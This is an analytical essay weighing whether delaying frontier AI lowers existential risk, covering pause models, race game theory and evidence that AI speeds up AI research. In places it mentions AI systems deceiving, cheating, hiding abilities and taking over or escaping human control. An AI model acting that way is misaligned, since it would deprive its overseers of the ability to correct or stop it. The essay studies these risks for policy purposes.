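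Suppose, using invented figures, that ten steps separate today's AI from the most capable AI anyone wants to build. Each step has a hazard of 0.02, and developers then spend two months at the new level, with a state hazard of 0.005 a month. The total hazard is 10 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.30, which gives a 26% chance of disaster. If they spend four months at each level instead, the steps still contribute 0.20, but the total state hazard doubles to 0.20, and the chance of disaster rises to 33%. Slowing down increases the risk in this example because developers take the same steps but spend longer at each level.

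In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this reasoning to argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so growth leads people to act sooner to reduce the risk. In a later version (2025), they point out that much earlier work assumed stagnation was perfectly safe. They find that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

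This supports premise 4 only in part. The 2024 result applies to acceleration that speeds up every sector equally, including the protective ones, whereas an AI company that hurries to train its next model mainly speeds up capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. Their paper describes such a case in a passage quoted in the business commentary *Strategy* (2026). If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, going faster increases the total risk from new steps. Suppose that in the example above the monthly hazard from new steps grows with the square of the speed. Halving the speed then halves the step risk to 0.10, which makes the total 0.30, the same as at the faster pace.

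The more important way for a delay to reduce risk is through what people learn in the meantime. If safety research during the extra months halved every hazard in the example, the total would fall to 0.20 and the chance of disaster to 18%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a condition for when this is worth the wait. If development afterwards continues as it would have done, a month's pause lowers the total risk when

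*m* × *A* > *w*

Here *m* is roughly the proportion of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard from existing systems.

Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI in that time. A one-month pause at the start lowers that chance to about 72%. Waiting is very worthwhile at that point, because *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002. By month 16 the condition for waiting no longer holds, because the existing systems are already dangerous and little is left that new knowledge could protect. The 75% and several other figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the productivity of safety research is fitted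 to them. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%.

So premise 4 is most plausible if safety research achieves little, or if today's systems are already about as dangerous as later ones will be. It is least plausible if today's systems are fairly safe, later ones will be dangerous, and people can learn from today's systems how to handle the later ones.

Other technologies also create state risk. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that safe superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so each year without it prolongs our exposure to them. On this view, delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined, and increase it if AI is less dangerous.

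### Lives lost while cures wait

Amodei has a personal reason for wanting AI to advance medicine. In the September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI brings such cures forward, any delay will harm people who would have been cured sooner, though nobody can identify them in advance.

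Bostrom takes this argument further in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. If everyone now living will otherwise die of age or illness, even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. For many sets of assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment. The LessWrong user wolajacy goes further still in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), calling it worse never to build superintelligence than to accept a moderate risk of extinction.

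About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption most favorable to speed, then 0.75% of the people now living would die because of a year's delay. By this rough calculation, the delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

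Whether a year could do that depends on how large the risk is and how productive safety research is. With the productivity that Gan assumes, a year's pause at the start of his scenario removes nearly two thirds of the total hazard. The gain would be about 3 percentage points at an estimated risk of 5%, which is four times the loss from the delay, but only about 0.6 points at an estimated risk of 1%, which is slightly less than the loss. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the gain even at 5% would be about 0.4 points, too little to justify the year.

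The harm from delay is lower than 0.75%, since AI wouldn't end all deaths at once. New treatments need trials, factories and doctors, and medical researchers could keep using existing models while frontier progress slowed. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would do most of them very little harm, so anyone who gives them weight should accept much longer delays.

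Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for much faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, a chance of extinction as high as one in three can be acceptable. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, people should accept very little risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also reaches that conclusion in this case, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones makes an exception for technology that lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra income does.

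### A lead over authoritarian states

Amodei also fears that if the leading American companies slow down, an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI first. Delay would then have reduced one danger but led to another, because such a state might use the AI to control its own population and dominate other countries.

This is a good reason to keep a lead, but keeping one doesn't require going as fast as possible. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing. On those figures, the United States could delay for up to a year before losing its lead, but a delay of several years would need the rival's agreement.

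Gan uses these figures to work out whether a government could promise both to limit the danger and to keep the lead. In his scenario, the government limits the hazard to about 1.6% a month for each of three frontier companies and allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the companies used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12, which is enough unless safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In that case, the government could not keep both promises under any policy.

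One workable policy is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI on the original schedule, a year late. Computing power in the scenario quadruples during that year, so a company can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. However, customers would get no AI services from the company for two and a half years. A company would be unlikely to choose this policy and might not survive it. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a version with seven and a half months of learning also leaves an 8% risk, but gives up only 4% of the value of five years' services.

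Going faster may not protect an American company's lead over China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps even the weights. A company that slowed down to improve its security might therefore keep more of its lead.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing to superintelligence would be dangerous even for the country in the lead. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also start a war. States might hand over nuclear decisions to AI, misjudge each other's strength because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, or attack before a rival's advantage becomes permanent. Both sides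 might also cut corners on safety and lose control of their systems, and then it would hardly matter who had been ahead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win, but a long American delay would be dangerous if they have misjudged China.

### The overhang and other ways restraint can backfire

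If AI developers pause while chip factories keep working, the developers will have much more computing power when they resume, and they may then advance in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. People call this stock of unused computing power an overhang. Those who fear an overhang prefer steady progress now, so that society encounters new abilities one at a time.

In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of research grows with its square root. After a year's pause, a company has four times the computing power and does research twice as fast. If nobody learned anything during the pause, and step risk depended only on how far capability advanced, a pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the company would later pass more quickly through the most dangerous levels. The overhang argument holds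 only if large jumps are more dangerous than the same advance in small steps. That is plausible, since people have less time to notice a problem in one model before the next arrives, but nobody has measured the effect.

A government could also limit how much computing power companies use for research after a pause, as in the policy that begins with a year of safety research. The overhang is most dangerous if a pause collapses and everyone restarts at full power, a risk the AI Futures Project warns about in the case of international agreements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes stopping companies from using a new model for a fixed period while letting them continue training. One reason is that blocking training would create an overhang of ideas, which developers would keep discovering during the block and could apply all at once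 when it ended.

An almost opposite worry about restraint is that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress, and that restarting would be difficult. wolajacy argues this because AI's recent progress depends on huge and growing investment, and investors are easily frightened. The overhang argument assumes that computing power keeps accumulating during a pause, while this one assumes that the money for it runs out, so a critic of pausing can't rely fully on both. The AI winter argument also shows only that a pause would delay superintelligence, perhaps by decades, and not that it would prevent it, because wolajacy expects chips to keep improving even in a winter.

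Restraint can also backfire because it comes at the wrong time. One rule that Gan examines makes companies do their research with models that are 21 months old. This slows progress most near the end of the scenario, when running the existing systems is most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points, and limits on the share of computing power that goes to research would raise it by about five points. Both rules lower the risk if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

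### What extra time would be for

People who want to slow down therefore have to say what they would do with the time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that they had no good answer in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, cheat or hack. He now believes that using an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

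Gan's calculations partly support this preference for waiting. If safety research stays equally productive as models improve, and its findings stay useful, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of any early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is month 9. Even then the later pause is only slightly better, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for the early one. Amodei's argument needs research to become more productive and early findings to lose their use, and he gives reasons to believe both happened in the years since 2023, when models changed enormously.

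The argument applies only to technical research, though. Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how people should use AI. Lawmakers could have started on that in 2023, and companies could have improved their security against theft, even without a model that could deceive people.

Proposals in 2026 for using extra time are fairly specific. Researchers could study why models misbehave by looking for causes inside the networks, then test whether a remedy still works on the next model. Some faults also take longer to find than companies now allow. annawang mentions faults that appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works for a long time or remembers earlier tasks. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) recommends that outsiders measure how fast AI is progressing, how much of the research it does, and what companies use their computing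 power for. Without these measurements, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to a pause. He also wants evaluators inside companies to investigate incidents and look for hidden abilities.

Researchers disagree about how much time all this needs. Christiano, who defended his early work on human feedback partly on the grounds that it would help later safety research, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The pause he wants would end only when alignment and security reach the required level, which could take much longer than a year or two.

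Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants many years of slowdown and a deal with China because he does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He would begin with a pause, partly to show China's leaders that the United States was serious. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he says little about international coordination in his November essay.

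Nobody can settle this disagreement yet, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The two men may also have different standards. A year that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would reduce it greatly, as Amodei says, but the remaining risk would still be far from very small.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

As AI speeds up its own development, less time remains for any of this. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator, which spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic. Its staff examined internal results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They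 tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up.

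Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the growth of computing power doesn't change, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
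2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so staying at the higher rate takes more and more help from AI. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimate informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. However, people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's figure relies on guesses at every step.

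In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

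Both findings could be right, because the companies, models and measures differ. Writing code may not be what limits Google DeepMind's progress. But each company knows more about itself than outsiders do and has commercial reasons to care how the result looks. Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building later AI models a major factor in recent gains.

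METR's report changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Because one report changed these forecasts so much, they could easily change again.

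### What particular delays would buy

Companies and campaigners have proposed several ways to slow this process. Anthropic has adopted two small ones, the six-week delay to pretraining and a 14-day waiting period during which it won't use a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much each measure would delay certain milestones. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others are median estimates that Lifland reports.

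| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automatable | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automatable | 3.5–5 months |
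| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The two sets of figures are fairly close, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

The pretraining delay achieves so little because it postpones only one training run, while Anthropic's researchers keep working with the same AI assistants. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but slightly raising its estimate of two or three days wouldn't change much.

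Waiting periods would delay progress more, but still by far less than Amodei's year or two, because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the newest model would make research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the model from 60 days earlier makes it 1.8 times as fast. With the older model, research runs at 90% of the speed possible with the newest, so the company loses only six days of progress in 60. Later, when models improve faster, the newest might make research ten times as fast and the older one five times. The company then loses 30 days in 60. Over nine such periods, or about 18 months, the losses would total between 54 and 270 days. Because the losses grow as models improve faster, a waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones.

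Critics can reach a similar conclusion without a computer model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during the waits. Häggström compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to slow down slightly.

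The figures in the table depend on several assumptions, most importantly how much AI contributes to research. If Google DeepMind's October finding held for the whole industry, a waiting period would barely delay research, because the newest model would add little to its speed. Waiting periods have the greatest effect when AI is doing most of the work, which is also when people most need the time.

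For the 60–90 day wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. If a company could use slightly better versions without waiting, the delay would be shorter. A commitment by one company also doesn't slow down the others, so Anthropic's 14-day commitment might reduce its lead and delay the frontier by less than the table shows.

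The dates depend even more on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models two such skills separately: predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, and recognising which measured gains have real value. The second is harder to train because nobody can check it quickly. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI in the model can outperform top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, it takes until February 2029. That 20-month difference is five times the delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day waiting period.

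A slower takeoff would give safety researchers more time without any company or government having to negotiate for it, but nobody can count on one. To gain a year or more deliberately, companies would have to accept much stricter limits than they have so far. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. In Gan's scenario, where AI speeds up research less, the models would have to be 21 months old to delay progress by a year.

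## When racing is best for each group and worse for all

A company that accepts strict limits alone loses ground to its rivals, so each company may race even if all would prefer to slow down together. In that case, premise 5 (that what is right for each group individually is right for all of them together) is false. Whether companies are in this position depends mainly on how much danger they share and what each knows about the others.

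### How the size of the danger changes the game

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or hold back. If nothing goes wrong, each earns 6 when both hold back and 8 when both race, because faster progress brings better products sooner. A company that races alone earns 10 and leaves its rival with 2. If anyone races, there is also some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing. The tables show average payoffs after allowing for this risk, with A's payoff first. (All the figures are invented.)

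If the risk is 10%, both companies prefer racing:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1.8 | 7.2, 7.2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 9 rather than 6 if B holds back and 7.2 rather than 1.8 if B races. The same is true of B. When both race, each gets 7.2, more than the 6 each would get if both held back, so premise 5 holds.

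If the risk is 30%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 1.4 | 5.6, 5.6 |

Racing is still better for A whatever B does. But now both race and get 5.6, when they could have had 6. Each company has chosen correctly for itself, and premise 5 is false.

If the risk is 50%, they are in a trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
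|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. Premise 5 fails here in a different way, because the right choice for one company depends on what it expects the other to do.

With these payoffs, the type of game changes twice as the risk rises. At 25%, racing together becomes worse than holding back together, and at 40%, racing alone also becomes worse than holding back together.

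The remedy depends on the type of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so a promise from B would not help. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would turn the game into a trust dilemma, and a penalty of more than 4.2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other company did. In the trust dilemma, the companies can both hold back without a penalty if each is confident enough that the other will. At a risk of 50%, A should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. At a risk of 80%, it needs to be only about 23% sure, because it has much less to gain from racing.

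The companies also have to agree about the danger. Suppose A puts the risk at 10% and B at 50%. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and expects 4 from racing and 1 from holding back, so it races too. The less worried company therefore determines what both do, which is a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

The tables assume that one racer creates as much danger as two, so if B is going to race anyway, A's restraint makes nobody safer. This is an extreme form of premise 3. If a second racer added to the danger, A could be right to hold back even if B races. With these payoffs, though, A's racing would have to cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than three quarters.

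### Which dilemma is it?

People who want their country to race often describe a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from that description and try to show that the real situation is closer to a trust dilemma. They write mainly about the United States and China, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They correct one country's payoffs in three steps:

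| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Counting the risks of racing | Doubting the prize | Counting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first correction lowers the value of a race between the two. Racing raises the risks of war, misuse and loss of control, and it also makes much safety research less useful. A test that shows a system is dangerous helps only if somebody can then stop, which is hard for a country in a race.

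The second correction lowers the value of winning. With only a small lead, the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else, contrary to what those who favour racing expect. A rival that fell behind could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it.

The third correction raises the value of mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate can also share safety techniques, prevent misuse together and reduce the chance of war. The final column shows a trust dilemma.

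Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, and on that basis the third correction matters most. After the second, racing alone is exactly as good as holding back together, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a country would never do worse by racing. Restraint becomes attractive only when the third correction adds cooperation, which they expect to require ways of checking that countries keep their word and of penalising those that don't. Countries would need the same things to escape from a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that governments could create a trust dilemma, but a weaker one that governments are already in it.

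They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and add that racing makes the rival more likely to race, by frightening it and by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they also argued that a race to AGI had not begun, because governments were spending little on frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. They may have been right about governments, but the leading companies were already competing hard.

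Other work reaches a similar conclusion. Katzke and Futerman had argued in 2024, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it makes war and loss of control more likely for everyone, including the winner. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the answer varies. Two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four situations can arise:

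- Both states race whatever they might prefer jointly. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each state will pause if the other does, as in a trust dilemma.
- The leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- Both states pause, because catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it for either.

A larger expected loss or a smaller advantage for the winner moves states away from racing. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently seems limited, but they think this room is growing because experts and the public are increasingly worried. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what a government would give up. The paper is also not independent support for *Against racing to AGI*, since Dung co-wrote both. Two of its other authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,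 which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Companies may also be tempted to overtake a leader that slows down out of caution. The slowdown raises the follower's chance of winning, and a company that was a distant third may decide for the first time that racing is worth the risk.

### What the companies say they want

The heads of two leading companies have said publicly that they would prefer a joint pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that an enforceable agreement in which both sides slow down was very hard to get.

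If they meant it, the companies are not in the situation of the first table, where both prefer racing. Amodei's answer fits either of the other two, because in a prisoner's dilemma, too, both companies would rather hold back together than race together, though each would still race if it were sure that the other would hold back. Hassabis was asked what he would do if he knew that the others would pause, so his answer, taken literally, describes a trust dilemma.

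There are good reasons not to take the answer literally. The condition was not going to be met, so agreeing required no action, and a reputation for caution helps with recruits and regulators. A chief executive who planned to race during a pause would have said the same thing. Preferences can also change, or depend on details that a short answer leaves out. By November, Amodei was calling a general halt undesirable as well as infeasible. His company's six-week delay to pretraining is better evidence of a willingness to hold back, because the company gave up time without waiting for anybody else, but it was a small step.

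### A race in which companies can respond

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) set out the original model of an AI race. In the model, each developer decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Competition makes developers sacrifice more, and they can sacrifice more still if they know how far their rivals have got, because a developer in a close race has the most to gain from doing so.

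Real companies don't decide just once. They watch their rivals and change speed, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when this is enough for two companies that care only about profit to slow down without a government making them. Their model has five parts:

1. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, racing flat out. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1.
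2. The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead.
3. A safety threshold marks the most capable AI that people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, so a company that races will outrun it.
4. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate λ that may rise as the frontier gets further ahead. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.
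5. A company's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Companies also value later profits less, at a yearly discount rate *r*.

Pacing here means moving along the threshold at speed *g*. If both companies start level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant, the two policies are worth

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − α + β + λ)

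in multiples of a company's current yearly profit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that α = 0.30, β = 0.20, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15. When both companies race, each one's profit grows by 30% a year through its own progress and shrinks by 20% through its rival's, for net growth of 10%. When both pace, they move at half speed and profits grow by 5%. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. Profits grow faster under racing, but the hazard acts like extra discounting because the company may not survive to earn later profits.

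| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Racing is worth | Pacing is worth | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Only pacing |

The last column refers to equilibria, where neither company can gain by changing its own plan. The boundaries are at (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 5% here, and (1 − *g*)α, which is 15%.

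Below 5%, pacing can't last, because a company that races gets at least the value of racing, whatever its rival does. If that is more than the value of pacing, at least one of them will start racing.

Between 5% and 15%, pacing is better for both companies, yet they may still race. Suppose the hazard is 10% and each company has to choose a speed once and keep to it for ever. The same formulas then give a prisoner's dilemma:

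| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 3.3, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 |

This changes if the groups can respond to each other. If A starts to race and B sees it at once and races too, A gets 6.7 rather than 20, so it does better to keep pacing.

That threat works only if each company expects the other to keep pacing as long as it does itself. If A expects B to race regardless, A gains nothing by slowing down, because B would carry the frontier past the threshold alone and A would face the same danger with lower profits. B can reason the same way about A, so both race, and neither can get from 6.7 to 10 by changing only its own plan. Both would have to change their expectations of each other at the same time, so showing that a slowdown would be better for everyone isn't enough to bring one about.

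When the yearly hazard is above 15%, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, because a company with a small lead gains from slowing down even if its rival won't. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and slows down for a month while the rival catches up. The frontier stays safe for that month, but the leader loses half a month of progress, which lowers all its later profits by 1.25%. At a yearly hazard of 15%, a month of danger would lower its expected profits by the same amount, so slowing down is better at any higher hazard.

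These results assume that the companies start at the threshold. If they are already well past it, a pause leaves existing systems as dangerous as before until safety research catches up. With the same figures and a hazard of 10%, companies that are tied would rather pause than race if safety research needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they would rather keep racing. Companies that wait too long to slow down can therefore lose the incentive to do so.

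Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because companies that move with the threshold give up less growth. Patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger comes late in a race.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new models private for some time before releasing them. A company could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. In the example, the effect of this delay depends on the hazard. At 5.5% a year, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, a delay of more than about six months removes the incentive to pace. At 10%, the incentive remains even with a delay of almost six years. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about four months before their general release, which on these figures would matter only if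 the hazard were barely above 5%. An evaluator inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a system does no harm before release, which is optimistic when companies use their newest models in their own research.

The companies in this model count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 5% a year, ten years of racing carry a 39% chance of disaster, and the two companies would be indifferent between racing and safety. At 3% a year, the chance of disaster over ten years is 26%, and both companies would prefer to race. So premise 5 can be true of the companies but false of everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they cared about wider losses.

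### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July, models companies that advance at full speed until they decide to stop, and can't restart once they have. The danger comes only from developing stronger systems, so it ends when the last company stops. In the terms used earlier, this is step risk, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is about state risk.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where further progress would not be worth the danger to it even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. That point can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, another year of development raises the value of the market to a company by 30%. If the companies always split the market equally, they stop once the hazard reaches 0.3 a year. If customers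 move to the better system, the same year of development also gains the company market share, and the two may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8 a year, which is a 55% chance of disaster in a year.

If news of a stop travels slowly, the first company to stop loses ground, and the danger continues until the other company finds out. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. With a short delay, both always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may go past the limit. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

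The companies also have to trust each other. Suppose each thinks the other might be the kind of company that never stops, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- When trust is moderate, the companies may stop at once or may race until disaster, depending on what they expect.
- When trust is high, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race for ever. The chance falls with the square of the odds that a rival is the kind that never stops, so halving those odds cuts it to about a quarter.

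A modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse than no improvement. When trust is moderate, a company that can find out sooner that its rival has stopped loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. If companies can find out even sooner, stopping first becomes safe again. Nobody has worked out where real companies are on this scale.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in whose model information about rivals adds to the danger, but the two models concern different kinds of information. A developer that can choose only once may cut corners when it learns that the race is close, while a company that can respond to its rival is reassured to learn that the rival has stopped. Monitoring that confirms a halt without revealing how capable a company's systems are would avoid much of the problem.

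### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, rather than modelling what perfectly rational companies would do. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one of two companies in a race for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

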